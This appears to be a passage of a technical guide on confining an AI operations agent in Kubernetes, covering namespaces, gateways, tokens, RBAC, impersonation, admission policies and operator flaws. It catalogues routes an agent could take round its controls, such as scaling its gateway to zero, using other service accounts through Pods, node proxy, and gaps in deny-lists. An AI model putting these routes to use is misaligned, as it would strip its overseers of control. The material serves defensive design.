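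*Agentic Control Plane* describes a cluster that runs Sympozium, software that starts each agent as a Pod. Version 0.1.3 always put the agents in the same namespace as their controller and the webhook that enforces their policies. When an add-on for the agents needed access to the node's processes and files, the owner switched the whole namespace to the most permissive Pod security standard, which no longer stopped Pods there from taking over the node. The Kubernetes project advises treating boundaries inside a namespace as weak in any case. Both clusters are small private projects, so they don't show how companies usually place their agents, but the second owner had little choice because the software fixed the placement.

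Separate namespaces make a real boundary possible and use negligible resources, according to Kubernetes. Podala Narasimha's reference design puts agents, the gateway, tool servers and sandboxes in four separate namespaces. But namespaces don't cover cluster-scoped objects such as webhook configurations, and network policies have no effect unless the network plugin supports them. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* also notes that none of the usual namespace controls prevent Pods from different tenants from sharing a node.

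An administrator can reserve nodes for the gateway by putting a taint on them, which keeps away any Pod that doesn't declare a matching toleration. But the Pod's author writes the toleration, so an account that can create Pods can send them to the gateway's nodes unless an admission rule prevents it. An account that can patch nodes, like the agent's in the first home cluster, can remove the taint. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a skilled attacker who takes over one node may also be able to use the permissions of its kubelet, the program that runs Pods there, to reach workloads on other nodes. Separate nodes are still worth paying for if the agent runs code it has written, because code that escapes its container won't be on the same node as the gateway's credentials.

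A virtual control plane is an option between separate nodes and a separate cluster. It gives a group of users their own API server, datastore and controllers, while their Pods still run on nodes that a host cluster manages. An agent could have wide permissions over cluster-scoped objects in the virtual cluster while its gateway ran in the host cluster. A virtual control plane uses somewhat more resources than namespaces do, and any problems with shared nodes still have to be solved separately.

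A gateway in a separate management cluster keeps running when the administered cluster fails, so people can still see the agent's calls and end its sessions. They still need a working route to the failed cluster to repair it. The roles and admission policies that limit the tool servers have to stay in the administered cluster because its API server enforces them. Moving the gateway therefore takes one of the inventory's controls out of the administered cluster and leaves several others there.

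The two clusters may also share things outside Kubernetes. If they are in one cloud account, a cloud identity that can delete clusters there can delete the management cluster, which contains the gateway. If one repository defines both, a merged change can alter the gateway as easily as an application. Argo CD can connect the clusters more directly because it stores the credentials for other clusters it deploys to as Secrets, as Argo CD's *Projects* shows. If an instance in the administered cluster also deploys to the management cluster, the management cluster can be reached from the administered one. That instance should run in the management cluster instead. A shared identity provider creates both kinds of loop. Anyone who can edit its groups may be able to become an administrator of both clusters, and if it fails, people may be locked out of both.

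Dedicated clusters are expensive to maintain, especially on a company's own hardware, though a managed service takes over part of the work. A hosted gateway takes over more, but the vendor may then hold credentials for the cluster, and the gateway depends on a connection to the vendor. It is cheaper to start by moving only some components out of the agent's cluster. Red Hat suggests in its guide to running OpenClaw agents that the trace store can run in a separate cluster, where an agent with permissions only in its own cluster can't delete the traces.

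The shop uses separate namespaces and keeps its vault and logs outside the cluster. This is the cheapest arrangement in which ordinary permissions can protect the gateway. A company whose agent administers many clusters has more reason to use a management cluster, because it can spread the cost over all of them.

### When the agent administers the second cluster too

Suppose the shop later moves its gateway to a management cluster and, to save work, asks the same agent to keep that cluster up to date. The agent can again scale the gateway to zero or change its rules, because the gateway is a workload in a cluster the agent administers. Moving the gateway to a third cluster would leave the same problem if the agent administered that cluster too.

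Having two agents administer each other's clusters doesn't solve this either. If agent A can change the workload that runs agent B, A can use B's identity to do anything B can do, including changing A's gateway.

The chain has to end in a cluster that no agent can change. This is easier if that cluster runs only the gateway, the tool servers and the log store, because it then needs few changes and people can make them themselves. An agent can still read the cluster's metrics and propose upgrades as pull requests, as long as a person merges them and the agent cannot change the merge rules.

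## Giving the agent its own identity and roles

The shop's agent has to authenticate to the gateway, and the tool server behind the gateway has to authenticate to the API server. Setting this up means creating the accounts, then deciding what tokens their Pods receive, then writing the roles.

### One account for each program

Podala Narasimha gives every agent and every class of tool server its own service account, and never uses a namespace's default one. Any permission an administrator gives to the default account also goes to every Pod in that namespace whose author didn't name an account. Kubernetes also puts each service account in a group for its namespace and another for the whole cluster, so a binding that grants permissions to either group also grants them to the agent. Anyone creating an account for an agent should look for such bindings first.

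The shop creates an account called ops-agent in the agents namespace and gives it no permissions. It also splits its tool server in two. The existing k8s-server makes changes, while a new one, k8s-reader, fetches logs and the state of Pods. Logs may contain hostile text, and the split keeps a flaw in the code that handles them from exposing an account that can patch anything.

Neither the agent nor a tool server should borrow a person's credential. Kiro had its engineers' permissions, which turned out to be wider than anyone intended. Borrowing also makes the agent's changes appear under the engineer's name in the audit log, and revoking the credential to stop the agent locks the engineer out during an incident. The worst credential to lend is one in the system:masters group. According to the Kubernetes documentation, members of this group skip every RBAC check, and removing their bindings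 doesn't reduce their access.

### Tokens for the right audience

A token's audience is the service that should accept it. The agent needs a token that the gateway will accept and has no use for one that the API server will accept. The relevant part of its Pod specification looks like this:

```yaml
spec:
  serviceAccountName: ops-agent
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  volumes:
  - name: gateway-token
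    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          path: token
          audience: agent-gateway
          expirationSeconds: 600
```

The third line keeps the usual API token out of the Pod. The volume supplies a different token, which the API server rejects because it was issued for a different audience. According to *Kubernetes service account tokens*, the shortest lifetime Kubernetes allows is ten minutes and the default is one hour. The node replaces the token before it expires.

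An administrator can also turn off automatic token mounting on the service account, but anyone who creates a Pod can reverse this, because the Pod's own setting overrides the account's. A sandbox that runs code the agent has written should have no token.

The gateway can check a token's signature itself or send the token to the API server for review. Kubernetes recommends the review, because the API server rejects a token as soon as the Pod it belongs to is deleted. A gateway that only checks signatures will accept a stopped agent's token until the token expires, which could take up to ten minutes here. However, a gateway that relies on the review can't authenticate anyone while the API server is down.

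The two tool servers do need API tokens, and the short-lived ones that Kubernetes mounts by default are suitable. They should not use tokens stored as Secrets, which don't expire. Kubernetes stopped creating those automatically in version 1.24, but people can still make them by hand, and k8s-server used an old one to reach the shop's admission policies. Short-lived tokens are also easier to trace. *KEP-4193*, a Kubernetes enhancement proposal, describes how an administrator who notices strange requests can take the token's identifier from the audit log and find the entry that shows who requested the token.

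### Read access first, then named writes

An agent's first role should contain only the verbs get, list and watch. Kubernetes' built-in view ClusterRole covers most objects in a namespace and leaves out Secrets and roles. But its contents can change, because a controller adds the rules of any ClusterRole that carries a particular label. Installing an add-on may therefore widen what the agent can read without anyone editing its role. A role that lists each object type explicitly avoids this. Wildcards are riskier still, since they also cover object types and verbs that later versions introduce.

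The built-in roles that grant write access are too broad for an agent. The `edit` role lets it read Secrets and run Pods under any service account in the namespace, and `admin` also lets it create roles and role bindings there.

The shop writes a Role for each application namespace instead. This is the one for production payments, with its binding:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
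kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: prod-payments
  name: agent-changes
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  namespace: prod-payments
  name: agent-changes
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
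  name: k8s-server
  namespace: agent-gateway
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: agent-changes
```

The tool server can now read every Deployment in prod-payments but patch only checkout. An empty resourceNames list matches every object, so deleting the last name from the list would let the server patch every Deployment in the namespace. The shop also has to remove the older binding that let k8s-server patch all the Deployments, because RBAC has no deny rules that could override it.

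Podala Narasimha would never give an agent a ClusterRole with write verbs. This is stricter than necessary, because a ClusterRole that the shop attached with eight RoleBindings would grant nothing outside those eight namespaces. But somebody could later attach the same ClusterRole to the whole cluster with a single ClusterRoleBinding, which is impossible with a Role. Ruling that out seems worth maintaining eight nearly identical Role files.

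### The built-in check on granting permissions

The API server stops an account that can edit roles from giving itself more permissions, through a check called privilege escalation prevention. To create or change a Role, the account must already hold every permission in it, either in that namespace or cluster-wide. For a ClusterRole, it must hold them cluster-wide. To create or change a binding, it must hold every permission in the role that the binding refers to.

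The `escalate` and `bind` verbs lift these restrictions. An account with `escalate` on roles can add permissions it lacks to a role, and an account with `bind` on a role can give that role to anyone, including itself. An administrator can limit `bind` to named roles, which makes it much safer than `escalate`.

Suppose the shop had let k8s-server edit roles in prod-payments. The API server would refuse to let it add permission to read Secrets to its own Role, because k8s-server can't read Secrets there. But k8s-server could still give another account its permission to patch checkout, and that account would keep the permission after an engineer revoked k8s-server's. If k8s-server could also delete bindings, it could cut off the on-call engineers, because the API server's check applies only to creating and changing roles and bindings.

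The check also applies to whoever submits a role, who may not be whoever wrote it. A GitOps controller with administrator's rights passes the check whatever the role it applies from a repository contains. Admission policies have no equivalent protection. In *KEP-5681*, a proposal for extending Kubernetes authorization, Käldström (2025) points out that anyone who can create an admission policy can use one to block every write in the cluster until an administrator removes it.

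The largest gap is that an account can often gain permissions without editing a role. The account k8s-server reached the shop's policy installer through a Deployment, a service account and a Secret, and the check flagged none of them. Denying the agent write access to roles and bindings, as Podala Narasimha does, is necessary, but other permissions need the same scrutiny.

### Permissions that amount to more than they say

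Most of the entries below come from Kubernetes' RBAC guidance. The entry on running commands in Pods comes from Podala Narasimha, who excludes that permission from agents' roles because it is a direct path to escalation. The Kubernetes guidance refers to creating workloads, but patching a Pod template has the same effect.

| Permission | What it amounts to | Safer grant |
|---|---|---|
| Create or patch workloads | Use of every service account in the namespace and of any Secret a Pod there can mount; control of a node if the namespace allows privileged Pods | Patch on named Deployments, in a namespace with no powerful accounts and at least the Baseline Pod security standard |
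| Get, list or watch Secrets | Every credential stored there; list and watch return the contents just as get does | None, or get on one named Secret |
| Create tokens for service accounts | Acting as any service account in the namespace | None, or creation for one named account |
| Impersonate | Everything the impersonated identity can do | Constrained impersonation, for named people and actions |
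| Run commands in Pods (pods/exec) | Whatever the container can do, with its token and its Secrets | A diagnostic tool with a fixed set of commands |
| Node proxy (nodes/proxy), even with get alone | Running commands in every Pod on the node, outside admission control and the audit log | The narrower kubelet permissions, such as nodes/metrics |
| Create and approve certificate requests for API clients | A credential in any name, including a system component's | None; leave approval to administrators |
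| Create PersistentVolumes | Access to the files of a node, and through them possibly to other containers | PersistentVolumeClaims, which request storage that others define |
| Patch Namespace objects | Looser Pod security, and network access that depends on labels | None; leave labels to the platform team |
| Edit admission webhooks | Reading every object that passes through admission, and changing it if the webhook is a mutating one | Read access to the webhook configuration |

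Node proxy access is easy to grant by accident, because monitoring tools have long needed it to collect kubelet metrics and a rule that allows only the verb `get` looks harmless. Narrower permissions became stable in Kubernetes 1.36, so an agent that reads node metrics no longer needs node proxy access.

Teams will probably find pods/exec the hardest permission to withhold, since many engineers begin a diagnosis by running a command inside the failing container. RBAC can limit it to named Pods, but a Deployment's Pods get new names whenever the controller replaces them, so the list would soon be out of date. A tool that offers a few fixed commands, such as testing a database connection, covers some of the need. The tool server then holds the exec permission, so the team also has to plan for its takeover.

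### Two things RBAC cannot express

No grant for the first row of the table is completely safe. The shop's agent must be able to restart checkout, which it does with a patch, and RBAC can't limit which fields a patch changes because the authorization check receives the object's kind, namespace and name, but not its content.

Käldström gives several reasons for this design. Some requests have no content. Decoding the content of a request that the server will refuse would waste processor time and memory, and would give outsiders a way to overload the server. The content may also change after authorization, because admission controllers can modify it before the API server stores it.

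A team can sometimes avoid the problem by granting a different operation. For scaling, it can let an account patch only the deployments/scale subresource, which sets the number of copies of a Deployment and gives no access to the container image. For restarts, it could let the account delete Pods and rely on the controller to replace them. The account couldn't use this permission to change which program runs or which service account that program uses. But it could delete every Pod in the namespace, because the team can't list the Pods' names in advance to limit the permission to certain ones. Kubernetes also has an eviction request, which removes a Pod only if the number of copies left would meet a minimum that the team has set.

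Permission to evict pods seems better than patch permission for an agent that only needs to restart them, since the worst it can cause is an outage that the controllers repair. The shop's agent also adjusts memory limits, so the shop keeps the patch permission and uses admission control to restrict which fields the agent can change.

The other limit is that RBAC can restrict a patch to an object called checkout, but it can't restrict creation by name, because a new object's name may not be available when the server authorizes the request. An account that may create ConfigMaps in a namespace can therefore create one with any name, including a name that another program looks for and relies on. The same limit applies to deleting a whole collection. For creation, RBAC's only boundary is the namespace, which is a good reason to keep settings that other programs rely on out of any namespace where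 the agent can create objects.

Käldström's proposal, conditional authorization, would remove both limits. An authorizer could allow a request on a condition, such as a sensitive field staying unchanged, and the API server would test the condition once it had the object. The proposal schedules a first alpha version for Kubernetes 1.37. *Kubernetes v1.37* (Sharma, Tineo and colleagues, 2026) announced that release on 26 August. Alpha features can change or disappear, so a boundary built this year shouldn't depend on conditional authorization.

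### Acting for a person

Suppose a support employee who has no access to payments asks the agent to restart checkout. The API server accepts the request because the tool server, k8s-server, has permission to patch the checkout Deployment. The employee has then used the agent to exceed their own authority, which makes the tool server a confused deputy.

One remedy Podala Narasimha proposes is the standard token exchange procedure. The gateway swaps the employee's token for a narrower one that names both the employee and the agent, and a tool server carries out only what both are allowed to do. Every tool server must therefore check both sets of permissions correctly. The API server still identifies only k8s-server as the caller.

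The other remedy is impersonation, which Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes. The tool server authenticates as itself and names the person it is acting for in a header. The API server checks that the tool server may impersonate that person, substitutes the person's identity, and then authorizes the request as though the person had sent it. The support employee's request to restart checkout would fail, because the employee can't patch that Deployment. The audit log would contain both names, so an investigator could see who asked without matching it against the gateway's log.

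The ordinary impersonate verb gives the tool server too much access. An administrator can restrict whom the server may impersonate but not what it does as that person. If the on-call engineer is a cluster administrator, a tool server impersonating the engineer can edit the gateway, the admission policies and its own role, and the Role for prod-payments no longer limits it. Podala Narasimha recommends a rule restricted to certain users or groups, which helps only to the extent that those people's own permissions are narrow. The rule has to name groups as well as users, because permission to impersonate any group includes system:masters.

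Kubernetes suggests impersonation for human administrators, who can work from a weak account and choose each time whether to take on a stronger identity. An agent's tool server would impersonate automatically on every request, and Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) repeats a strong recommendation against letting controllers impersonate in this way.

That proposal introduced constrained impersonation, a beta feature that has been on by default since version 1.36. It uses separate permissions to control whom the tool server may impersonate and what it may do while impersonating them, such as patching Deployments in prod-payments. The person being impersonated must also be allowed to take the action. An engineer with administrator's rights could ask the agent to restart checkout, but the tool server couldn't use the engineer's identity to change the gateway. Kubernetes already uses the feature elsewhere.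 Its *Secure Status Reporting* shows how to stop a program that reports on one node's health from altering other nodes' reports.

The feature has limits that affect how a team sets it up:

- If the constrained check fails, the API server tries the old impersonate verb. A forgotten rule with that verb therefore cancels the restriction, and the team has to find and delete every such rule that applies to the tool server.
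- The permitted people and the permitted actions don't come in pairs. If the shop lets k8s-server patch Deployments for Ana and read Secrets for Ben, it can do both for both of them, provided they have those permissions themselves. Keeping the two apart takes two tool servers with separate accounts.
- It restricts verbs and kinds of object, so it can't tell a restart from a change of image any better than RBAC can.

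The developers plan to make the feature stable in version 1.38, which Kubernetes expects to release on 16 December 2026.

Impersonation also makes attribution depend on the tool server, which supplies the person's name. An attacker who takes over the server can make changes in the name of anyone it is allowed to impersonate. The audit log would still show that the requests came through k8s-server, but the person named might not have made them.

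A team whose on-call engineers all have the same permissions gains little from impersonation, since the gateway already identifies who made each request. The shop doesn't use impersonation for this reason. When several teams share one agent and aren't allowed to touch each other's services, constrained impersonation is worth the extra rules, because the API server will enforce the separation even if the gateway's rules are wrong.

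### The cloud role behind a service account

If a service account is linked to a cloud identity, its Pods get short-lived cloud credentials. Podala Narasimha prefers these to stored keys because the provider rotates them and logs their use. But RBAC doesn't record what these credentials allow, and an account with a modest role in the cluster may be able to delete the cluster from outside.

Anyone who can run Pods under an account can use the cloud role linked to it. If a Deployment in prod-orders runs under an account whose cloud role manages database backups, anyone who can patch that Deployment can reach the backups. The shop therefore has to count the cloud roles of all the application accounts as part of what k8s-server can effectively reach. It moves backup management to an account outside the eight namespaces for the same reason it moved the job that copied Secrets.

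The other way to gain a cloud role is to edit the link between a service account and a role. With some of the providers' mechanisms, an annotation on the service account selects the role, and a cloud-side rule controls which accounts can use it. An account that can edit service accounts can change the annotation, so the cloud-side rule has to reject accounts that shouldn't have the role. The rule should name one cluster, one namespace and one service account. If it accepts every account in the cluster, anyone who can write the annotation can choose the role.

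The platform team owns the link, so it has to keep the cloud-side rule where neither the agent nor its tool servers can write. The team should also check that the agent can't reach any cloud role that can edit cloud permissions, since the agent could use such a role to rewrite the link, or the role's own limits, without sending anything to the API server. Neither ops-agent nor the shop's tool servers have a cloud role.

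### Roles for a single run

The Roles described so far stay in place between tasks, so k8s-server can patch checkout even when nobody has asked it to do anything. An alternative is to create permissions when a task starts and delete them when it ends. In Sympozium (2026), each of an agent's skills runs in its own container beside the agent, with "ephemeral least-privilege RBAC" that the software removes on completion. An agent investigating a fault in staging-orders would then have no access to payments, and no permissions left to misuse when the task ends.

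Some program has to create those permissions, and the escalation check applies to it too. The program needs either every permission it will grant or the `escalate` or `bind` verb. Per-run roles therefore take standing authority away from the agent and concentrate it in the program that creates the roles. This is worthwhile if that program is simple, runs fixed code and reads no logs or tickets, but not if the agent can alter the program or get it to grant whatever the agent requests.

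The creator needs the fewest permissions if people write the roles in advance and the creator can only assign them. Following an example from Kubernetes, the shop could write a ClusterRole for the creator with two rules. One rule lets it create RoleBindings, and the other gives it the bind verb on only two ClusterRoles, read-workloads and patch-deployments.

If the shop attached the creator's ClusterRole with RoleBindings in the eight application namespaces, the creator could grant two known roles there and none in the five protected namespaces. It could grant both roles to itself, so its effective permissions include theirs. It couldn't create a third role to grant, as it could with the `escalate` verb.

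Deleting expired bindings needs its own permission, which RBAC can't limit well. An administrator writing the creator's role can't list the names of future bindings, so the role would have to allow deleting any binding in prod-payments, including those the on-call engineers depend on. A separate cleanup job, running under another account, can delete only expired bindings with a certain label. This keeps the delete permission away from the program that takes requests, although RBAC can't enforce the label restriction.

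Cleanup can also fail halfway. A binding refers to a service account by name, so if the job deletes the account but leaves the binding, the next account with that name gets the old permissions. Giving each run's account a random name prevents this.

The creator also has to start Pods for the runs, which lets it use any service account in the namespace where it starts them. That namespace should hold only the runs, and the creator should be in a separate, protected namespace. In the Sympozium installation that put agents in the same namespace as their controller, anything with permission to create a Pod there could use the controller's service account.

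For the shop, which has one agent and a few routine changes, fixed Roles are easier to review and have fewer ways to fail. Per-run roles make more sense as tasks become more varied, because a fixed Role has to cover every task the agent might receive.

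## Keeping the agent out of protected namespaces

The shop wants to let k8s-server change Deployments in the eight application namespaces but change nothing in the five protected ones. RBAC has no deny rules, so the shop can't grant access across the whole cluster and then exclude those five.

An administrator can keep the agent out of the protected namespaces with either an allow-list or a deny-list. For an allow-list, the administrator creates RoleBindings only in the eight application namespaces. A deny-list requires one ClusterRoleBinding, which covers the whole cluster, and an admission policy that refuses k8s-server's writes in the five protected namespaces. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, a guide to the company's managed Kubernetes service, recommends a separate RoleBinding in each namespace when an account needs access to several, and advises granting permissions in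 as few namespaces as possible.

The deny-list is quicker to set up, since it needs one binding instead of eight. Both approaches initially let k8s-server patch Deployments in the same eight namespaces. But the deny-list's ClusterRoleBinding grants that permission in all 13 namespaces, and only the admission policy blocks its use in the other five. If someone deletes that policy or it stops working, k8s-server can patch the gateway. With the allow-list, k8s-server never has permission to patch the gateway, so keeping it out doesn't depend on an admission policy.

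Admission control also doesn't check reads. Under the deny-list, k8s-server could still read the gateway's Deployment, including any settings in its environment variables. This matters more for k8s-reader, which fetches logs. A cluster-wide grant would let it read the logs of the gateway and the policy engine, and no admission policy could prevent that.

### A fourteenth namespace

Suppose the shop creates a namespace called `backups` for the program that manages its database backups, but doesn't change the agent's permissions. The program runs as a Deployment, and its service account has a cloud role that can delete those backups.

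With the allow-list, k8s-server has no binding in the `backups` namespace, so the API server rejects its requests there. With the deny-list, the ClusterRoleBinding covers `backups` as soon as the namespace exists, but the admission policy still lists only five namespaces. k8s-server can now patch Deployments in nine namespaces instead of eight, and through those in `backups` it can use the cloud role that deletes backups. The gap stays open until someone adds `backups` to the policy.

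Forgetting to update an allow-list does less harm than forgetting to update a deny-list. If the new namespace were prod-returns, which holds an application the agent is supposed to manage, the agent's first task there would fail with a 403 error and someone would add the missing binding. An omission from a deny-list causes no error, so it can last for months. Podala Narasimha's sample admission policy has such an omission, since it leaves out the gateway's own namespace.

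An admission policy can avoid the weakness of listing what to refuse by refusing every write by k8s-server outside the eight application namespaces. New namespaces then start out closed to k8s-server. The shop uses such a policy as a second check behind its eight RoleBindings, in case somebody later grants k8s-server more access than they meant to.

A company with hundreds of namespaces won't want to write bindings by hand, so its GitOps repository can hold a template that adds the binding to each new application namespace. The template should apply only to namespaces that someone has marked as applications, because applying it to every new namespace would also give the agent access to backups. Anyone who can edit the template or the marking can extend the agent's access, so both belong in the inventory of protected components.

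### Exact names, prefixes and labels

RoleBindings always work by exact name, while admission policies can also select namespaces by prefix or by label.

A namespace's exact name is the hardest identifier to tamper with, because nobody can rename a Kubernetes namespace or change its kubernetes.io/metadata.name label, which contains the name. Kyverno, a policy engine that runs as an admission webhook, uses this label to identify its own namespace.

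A prefix covers namespaces that don't exist yet. If the shop's admission policy lets the agent write to namespaces whose names begin with "prod-" or "staging-", it will let the agent write to a new namespace called prod-returns without an edit. But then whoever names a namespace decides whether the policy lets the agent write there, and an engineer who chooses the name prod-backups allows it. Prefixes also don't suit the shop's five protected namespaces, because their names have little in common and "kube-" matches only one of them.

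A label can state the purpose directly, for example `agent-access: allowed`. It is only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can edit the Namespace object. These can include the holder of an ordinary Role, because a Role that grants `patch` on namespaces allows edits to the Namespace object for its own namespace. The shop should let only its platform team set the label and treat a namespace without it as closed to the agent.

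Gatekeeper, another policy engine, lets a label exempt a namespace from its checks only if the namespace's name, or a matching prefix or suffix, is also listed in Gatekeeper's startup options. Without that second requirement, anyone who could modify a namespace could also exempt everything in it, as Gatekeeper's *Exempting Namespaces* explains. A separate webhook guards the label, according to cloudoperators' *OPA Gatekeeper*.

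Ending a namespace's exemption takes two steps in Policy Controller, Google's version of Gatekeeper. Google Cloud's *Exclude namespaces from Policy Controller* warns that taking a namespace off the list of permitted exemptions doesn't remove its label. Someone must also delete the label, or the API server will keep skipping the webhook for that namespace.

### Two meanings of "excluded namespace"

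A platform team may call a namespace "excluded" to mean that the agent can't write there. In a policy engine's documentation, the word usually means that the engine doesn't check what anyone writes there, as with the `excludedNamespaces` field in Gatekeeper's configuration. An engineer who adds `agent-gateway` to that field to keep the agent out instead removes Gatekeeper's checks from that namespace and doesn't change the agent's permissions.

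Exempting some namespaces from a policy engine makes sense because a webhook that blocks requests when it fails can also block its own recovery. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* gives the example of an administrator who deletes every node. Gatekeeper's Pods stop, and adding a node then requires approval from Gatekeeper, which has no node to run on. The administrator can recover by deleting the webhook's configuration, since webhooks don't check that change. A controller that automatically restores the configuration could interfere with the recovery.

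The bug report *Kyverno not excluding itself from its webhooks may completly block the cluster* describes a similar loop that didn't involve losing a node. In that installation, Kyverno checked its own namespace, so its Pods couldn't come back if they all died at once.

### What Kyverno and Gatekeeper skip by default

The two engines handle this problem differently. The defaults below come from Kyverno's development documentation, Gatekeeper's and Google's documentation, and Chainguard's *gatekeeper*, which lists the settings in that vendor's copy of Gatekeeper's installation package.

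| Default | Kyverno | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| If the engine doesn't answer | The API server refuses the request after 10 seconds | The API server lets the request through after 3 seconds |
| Namespaces the webhook skips | kube-system and kyverno | gatekeeper-system in Google's version; Chainguard's settings add no others |
| Other things it skips | Everything in kube-public and kube-node-lease; Node objects, Events and some other kinds; requests from nodes and from service accounts in kube-system | Deletions |
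| Where a team changes the exemptions | A ConfigMap in Kyverno's namespace | Namespace labels, options on Gatekeeper's Pods and a Config object in its namespace |

Kyverno blocks changes when it fails, so it has to exempt whatever it needs to restart. Gatekeeper can exempt less because the cluster still accepts changes when Gatekeeper fails, but those changes aren't checked against its rules.

Kyverno's and Gatekeeper's defaults would each weaken the shop's deny-list. A Kyverno rule that refused k8s-server's writes in the five protected namespaces would do nothing in kube-system or in Kyverno's own namespace, because Kyverno never receives those requests. A Gatekeeper rule would work in kube-system, but it wouldn't stop deletions until the team turned that check on, and writes would go through unchecked whenever Gatekeeper was down or slow. Gatekeeper relies on a regular audit of stored objects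 to find what it missed. The audit can find a Pod with no memory limit, but it can't detect that k8s-server changed a Deployment.

Kyverno exempts kube-system by default, which made some of one team's policies ineffective, including one meant to block certain uninstall jobs. *allow Kyverno policies webhooks in kube-system*, a proposed change to the project's cluster configuration, removes the exemption for the whole engine. Instead, each policy skips kube-system unless its author writes other conditions, so individual policies can still apply there.

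Some namespaces will remain exempt from the policy engine, and in those RBAC may be the only limit on what the agent can write. These namespaces are also among the most sensitive. They run the kind of system workloads for which Kubernetes intends its most permissive Pod security standard, so write access to them can amount to control of a node. The agent should have no write permission in any exempt namespace, even for a task as small as restarting DNS.

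Kyverno's exemption for service accounts is broader because it applies wherever those accounts act. If the shop had put its tool server in kube-system, Kyverno would have ignored the server's changes in prod-payments as well. This is one reason the agent and its tool servers need their own namespaces.

The exemption lists need protection too. An entry in Kyverno's ConfigMap can exempt a namespace, a user or a role, and Kyverno reloads the ConfigMap whenever it changes. A setting that is off by default stops everyone except Kyverno's own service account from altering Kyverno's resources. The shop keeps its engine and these settings in the policy namespace, where k8s-server has no binding.

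### What a namespace doesn't contain

A rule that refuses writes in five named namespaces never matches a cluster-scoped object such as a node or a PersistentVolume. If a ClusterRoleBinding gives an account a role that allows changes to these objects, the account can change them whatever the deny-list contains. A RoleBinding can't grant access to them at all. If the shop's agent ever needs to close a faulty node to new Pods, the shop should give that operation to a separate tool server with its own account. Kyverno couldn't limit what that account did to the node, because its default filters exclude requests about Node objects from policy checks.

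Shared storage can give a Pod access to another namespace's data even when RBAC keeps the namespaces apart, because the disk or file server that holds a volume's data has its own access rules. Suppose the gateway keeps its approval queue on the same network file share that the catalogue uses for product images. A catalogue Pod that can write to the whole share can delete the queue, although its service account has no permissions in agent-gateway. The Baseline Pod standard forbids volumes that expose a node's files, but a Pod's author can still mount a network share by its address. The Restricted standard prevents this by allowing only a short list of volume types. Giving the gateway its own storage, with separate credentials, is more dependable.

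### Operators that act across namespaces

People ask an operator for something by creating a custom resource, an object of a type that the operator defines. A developer might create one in staging-orders to request a database with three copies. The API server checks whether the developer may create that object, but not what the operator will do in response. If the operator then changes something in another namespace, it uses its own permissions.

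*Breaking the Bulkhead*, which first appeared in July 2025, examines how this goes wrong. In one pattern, a field in the custom resource names a Secret and its namespace, and the operator fetches the Secret without checking whether the requester is allowed to read it. In another, the operator responds to a new custom resource by creating a ClusterRoleBinding for a service account in the same namespace, which gives that account permissions across the cluster. In both, the operator is a confused deputy. The paper traces the problem to a mismatch of scope, in which the custom resource type belongs to a single namespace but its effects extend beyond that namespace.

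To find out how common this is, the researchers searched GitHub for Kubernetes operators written in Go and kept the 2,268 they could compile. They used CodeQL, a tool that analyses source code without running it, to trace data through each program. The analysis flagged an operator if data from an object in one namespace could determine which other namespace the operator acted on, or could flow into a cluster-scoped object. It didn't count references to the object's own namespace, since these don't cross a namespace boundary.

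The analysis flagged 317 operators, just under 14 percent, although the paper says "over 14%". Of these, 143 had only references to other namespaces, 122 had only references to cluster-scoped objects, and 52 had both. Secrets were the most common target inside namespaces, and 97 operators read them based on such a reference. Another 33 results involved creating ClusterRoleBindings.

These figures count suspicious code, and the paper gives no false-positive rate. When the researchers submitted it, developers had confirmed seven vulnerabilities, and six had received or were about to receive a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws. Some of the flagged operations are fairly harmless, such as reading a Namespace object, which was the most common one on cluster-scoped objects and appeared in 51 operators. The sample also counts an abandoned hobby project the same as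 an operator that thousands of companies run, so the 14 percent doesn't estimate how many clusters are at risk. It is still high enough that a defender should check each installed operator.

The paper's main advice to developers is to make a type cluster-scoped if its effects cross namespaces, so that only people with cluster-wide permissions can create objects of that type. Where possible, a custom resource should refer only to objects in its own namespace. Administrators often can't reduce an operator's permissions without breaking it, but they can limit who may create its custom resources. The researchers would also like operators to check the permissions of whoever made a request, but at present an operator usually can't see who that was.

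At least one project, OpenFeature, plans to follow the advice about scope in its operator, which supplies applications with settings that turn features on and off. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-60387*, a future release will add cluster-scoped types and stop implicitly looking up references in other namespaces. The advisory suggests restricting who can create two of the existing types until then.

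Ordinary features can also cause such flaws. Strimzi, an operator for the messaging system Kafka, documents a field that makes one of its components watch a different namespace. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55225* (2026), setting the field causes Strimzi to create a Role with full access to Secrets in that namespace and bind it to a service account in the namespace where Kafka runs. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-64171* describes a flaw in the MARIN3R operator that let people read Secrets from other namespaces. Red Hat rates it as moderate, noting that an attacker must already have permission to create a resource of one of the operator's types. A team could easily give an agent that permission for its normal work.

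Kyverno has had three flaws in 2026 that let a policy belonging to one namespace reach into others. In January, OSV's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026) rated the first 9.9 out of 10 for severity. A policy could make Kyverno call the Kubernetes API in other namespaces with Kyverno's own service account. The developers fixed this in versions 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 but missed an identical flaw in the way Kyverno reads ConfigMaps, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-41068* (2026) reported in April. OSV's *CVE-2026-41068* lists 1.17.2 as the version with the updated fix. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-54523* (2026) described a newer kind of namespaced policy that could make Kyverno create Secrets and RoleBindings in other namespaces, which version 1.18.2 prevents. A team that uses Kyverno to restrain an agent should run at least version 1.18.2 and shouldn't let the agent create Kyverno policies, even in an application namespace.

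The shop's k8s-server can't create custom resources, so the agent can't use it to exploit most of these flaws. But it can patch Deployments, and some operators act on annotations in ordinary Deployments, so the shop should check whether any of its own operators do. If the shop later lets the agent request databases through a custom resource, it should find out which fields can name another namespace and which cluster-scoped objects the operator creates. An admission policy can then reject any request that refers to a namespace other than its own.

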